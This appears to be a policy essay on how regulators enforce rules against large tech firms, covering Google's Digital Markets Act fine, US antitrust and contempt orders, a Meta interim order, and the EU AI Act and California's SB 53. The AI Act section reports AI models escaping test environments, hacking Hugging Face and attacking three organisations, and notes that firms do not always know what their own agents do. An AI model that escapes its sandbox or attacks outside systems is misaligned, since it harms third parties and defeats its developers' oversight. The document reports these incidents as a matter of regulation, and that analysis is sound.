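Google took longer to change its search results. The act forbids Google from ranking its own services, such as Google Flights, more favourably than similar services from other companies. The decision in European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) records that Google's duties began on 7 March 2024 and that the Commission opened proceedings 18 days later. Officials sent four requests for information that year. In March 2025 Google reported that it had made no further changes because it considered its existing measures sufficient. The Commission ruled against it on 23 July 2026, more than 28 months after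 its duties began.

*Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the total included €430 million for restrictions in Google's app store. The other €460 million was for search. Google had 60 days to comply and began changing its European search results after 47 days, on 8 September. *Google remanie ses résultats de recherche en Europe après une amende* (Benin Web TV, 2026) reports that Google faced penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide revenue if the changes were inadequate.

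A European who searches for a hotel may now see one specialised search service, such as Expedia, at the top of the page and two others in less detail. Lists of individual hotels and airlines appear further down, without live prices. Google's algorithm still decides which services appear, according to Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*. Google calls the change the largest fall in quality in the search engine's history, and says that its earlier changes under the act reduced free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. That figure comes from Google, which has an interest in making the law look harmful, but the objection is reasonable. If the changes mostly move bookings from hotels' own websites to Expedia, one large intermediary gains at the expense of many small businesses.

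The firms have also taken the Commission to court. Apple alone has brought five cases over the act, according to LB.ua's *Суд ЄС відхилив позов Apple проти нових технологічних правил блоку* (2026). In July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to the decision that its App Store and iPhone operating system fall under the act, though Apple could still appeal on points of law (Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules*). A month earlier, a court had partly sided with Meta (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026)). The act still applies during these lawsuits, since a firm generally has to comply while its case continues.

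### Antitrust orders

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. In September 2025 he decided on remedies and refused most of what the government wanted.

| What the Justice Department sought | What the judge ordered |
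|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | No sale |
| Possible sale of the Android operating system later | No sale |
| A ban on paying to be the default | Payments may continue, but not exclusive deals; he later limited default contracts to a year |
| Sharing search data with rivals | Sharing some of it with qualified competitors |

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by about 9% the next day, which suggests that investors had feared much worse. Mehta had serious reasons for his ruling. AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, and a ban on payments could have badly hurt companies that depend on them, such as Mozilla. But the ruling came nearly five years after the government sued, and both sides then appealed. The data-sharing order may matter most, and the EU adopted a similar measure in July 2026, when the Commission required Google to give rival search engines some anonymised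 data on rankings, searches and clicks, as Benin Web TV reported.

Apple responded much faster to an American judge than to the Commission's fine. In 2021, in Epic's case against Apple, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company to let American developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed this but charged up to 27% on those purchases. On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in contempt of court and barred it from charging anything on them. Apple changed its American rules within a day or so, and Spotify soon had an updated app with links to its own prices. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but said that Apple could charge some fee. The 2025 order worked quickly because it named a specific practice, left Apple no time to design a replacement and came from a judge who could punish further defiance. But it came more than three years after the original order.

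The EU can also issue orders before it has finished a case. Meta barred rival AI assistants from its WhatsApp messaging service, then let them back for a fee. The Commission found that the ban risked irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants, and ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years while the investigation continues (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). A fine several years later would not have revived a start-up that had closed in the meantime. The risk of acting early is that Meta may win the case after carrying its rivals' messages free of charge for years.

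### What AI laws have changed so far

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over the largest AI developers, but so far it has used only the mildest of them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

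Most large American developers had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The act still applies to both companies, but officials have to determine for themselves whether Meta meets its duties.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,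 said in November that some of the questions concerned outside experts' tests of the models and how firms monitor models after release, and that the firms had answered (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

The act's first serious test came from accidents during the firms' testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Virkkunen said that on 6 November the AI Office asked both firms how many such incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

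Her account also shows how hard detection is. Firms had filed the incident reports that the act requires, but the Commission still learned of some cases from the press. She added that firms sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That lowers the chance of punishment in the deterrence formula, and a larger fine can't make a firm report something it hasn't noticed. A duty to monitor agents closely might do more, because officials could check whether firms were monitoring them before anything went wrong.

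It isn't settled whether the act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed the act's scope. It exempts research, and the attacks happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The act gives that view some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as from use. The argument is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for one that no customer has used.

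Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both firms that month or in January. The timing affects the maximum fine, which under the act is based on revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion would have put the maximum at about $138 million for a decision in 2026. For a decision in 2027, its revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would put it above $489 million.

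The act's ban on AI tools that create nude or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. On the same day, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Many of the apps come from small developers who might ignore a fine, but Apple and Google can remove the apps from their stores.

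California's SB 53 has so far changed mainly what firms publish. Large developers publish safety frameworks to comply, though several had voluntarily written similar documents years before. Outsiders can compare a developer's releases with its published framework. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about how they are following their frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used this rule to accuse OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the promise applied only in narrower circumstances.

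The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes. A penalty of this size deters a large developer only through bad publicity or the lawsuits that might follow. Firms' reports to California on incidents and on the risks of models they use internally are confidential, so the public can't easily tell how candid the firms are.

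Illinois has passed a law providing for audits, which could address this weakness because an auditor with enough access can check whether a firm ran the tests it described. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to report bad news, as happened with company accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI can question witnesses and publish what it learns, but it can't punish a firm for unsafe testing.

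### Why some rules work better than others

Firms responded most clearly when officials could see what they were doing and could quickly raise the cost of refusing.

| Rule or order | What outsiders can check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on reporting illegal posts, Meta | The number of clicks | Meta promised two clicks instead of 11 to 20 |
| American order on payment links, Apple | Whether links appear and what they cost | Apple changed its rules within a day or so |
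| EU rules on search ranking, Google | The layout, but not the algorithm | Layout changed after 30 months |
| GDPR limits on using personal data | Consent banners, but rarely the use of data | Modest fall in tracking |
| SB 53 | The framework, but not most of the testing | Firms published frameworks |

Meta's duty to simplify its tool for reporting illegal content is the best example of a narrow duty. The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and found in October 2025 that Meta probably made reporting too hard. In November 2026 it made Meta's promises binding. The company has four months to let users report a post within two clicks, and it must stop urging them to consult a lawyer first (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). Any user will be able to check these changes, but it will be much harder to tell whether Meta removes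 the illegal posts, which is the purpose of reporting them.

That gap is the main weakness of narrow duties. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks. Similarly, a rule requiring five specific tests before an AI model's release would be easy to check, but a model could pass all five and still be dangerous. A broader rule requiring firms to make sure their models are safe would cover the real concern, but nobody could say exactly when a firm had broken it. A sensible compromise is to require specific actions, such as giving outside testers access for a set time, and let the regulator update the list as models change.

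Updating such a list takes staff. Ireland's data protection authority was responsible for most of the largest American platforms under the GDPR, because their European headquarters are there, and critics blamed it for years of slow decisions. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and policy instead of enforcement. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models and opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Whistleblowers may help more than another round of questionnaires, since they can report what a firm leaves out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups had urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the act. Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether the office has enough engineers to evaluate a frontier model properly.

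Control over market access is a regulator's strongest tool, because a firm can budget for a fine but not for losing its customers. This is partly why Italy got changes to ChatGPT within four weeks in 2023. Apple, a private company, has similar power over apps. Any app that broke its tracking rule risked removal from the App Store, and Meta expected to lose $10 billion a year as a result. By then, European regulators had been enforcing the GDPR for three years without a comparable effect on Meta's revenue.

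The AI Act's power to restrict a model gives the Commission similar control over frontier developers, but using it would deprive millions of Europeans of a product they rely on, as happened when firms withheld products themselves, and President Trump might respond with a tariff. The Commission is therefore more likely to restrict a single new model before people depend on it than one already in wide use. It could act that early only if developers shared test results that revealed the danger before release.
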